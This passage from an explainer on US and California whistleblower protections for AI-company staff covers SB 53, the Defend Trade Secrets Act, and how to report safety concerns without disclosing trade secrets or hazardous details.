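| Press | Little legal protection in the US | Little legal protection in the US | Little legal protection in the US |

Ganz and Koch note that international best practice is to protect people who go public about an urgent or grave danger, or one that the authorities persistently ignore. They don't recommend this protection for American AI laws because it would be unprecedented there.

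### Trade secrets and hazardous details

All three reports could contain trade secrets, and some could contain instructions that would help an attacker. SB 53 overrides contracts that would stop risk staff from making a protected report. It also exempts their reports from California's public records law, so a competitor can't use that law to get a copy. The attorney general can pass a report to lawmakers, the governor or other agencies, but must first seriously consider trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

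A separate federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer with the missing test result could probably use this protection, but the one who objects to a lawful practice probably couldn't. Someone who makes a protected report might still be liable for copying thousands of unrelated files.

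An employee can often leave the most sensitive material out of a report. To report the missing result, the engineer could name the test, its date, the people who ran it and where the company keeps the logs. An investigator with legal power to demand records could then ask for those logs. A report about a weak safeguard against biological weapons could give the success rate and leave out the prompts that defeated it. Omitting these details protects the public, but the report helps only if the agency is willing to ask for the rest and can store it securely.

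An engineer who is unsure whether something is dangerous could reveal secrets by asking an outside expert. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without disclosing confidential information. This should work for general questions, such as whether a certain kind of test is reliable, but it works less well when the answer depends on confidential logs.

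SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and it doesn't count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk. If the missing test result concerned a model built for the military, the engineer might have less protection in California than a colleague who found the same omission for a consumer product.
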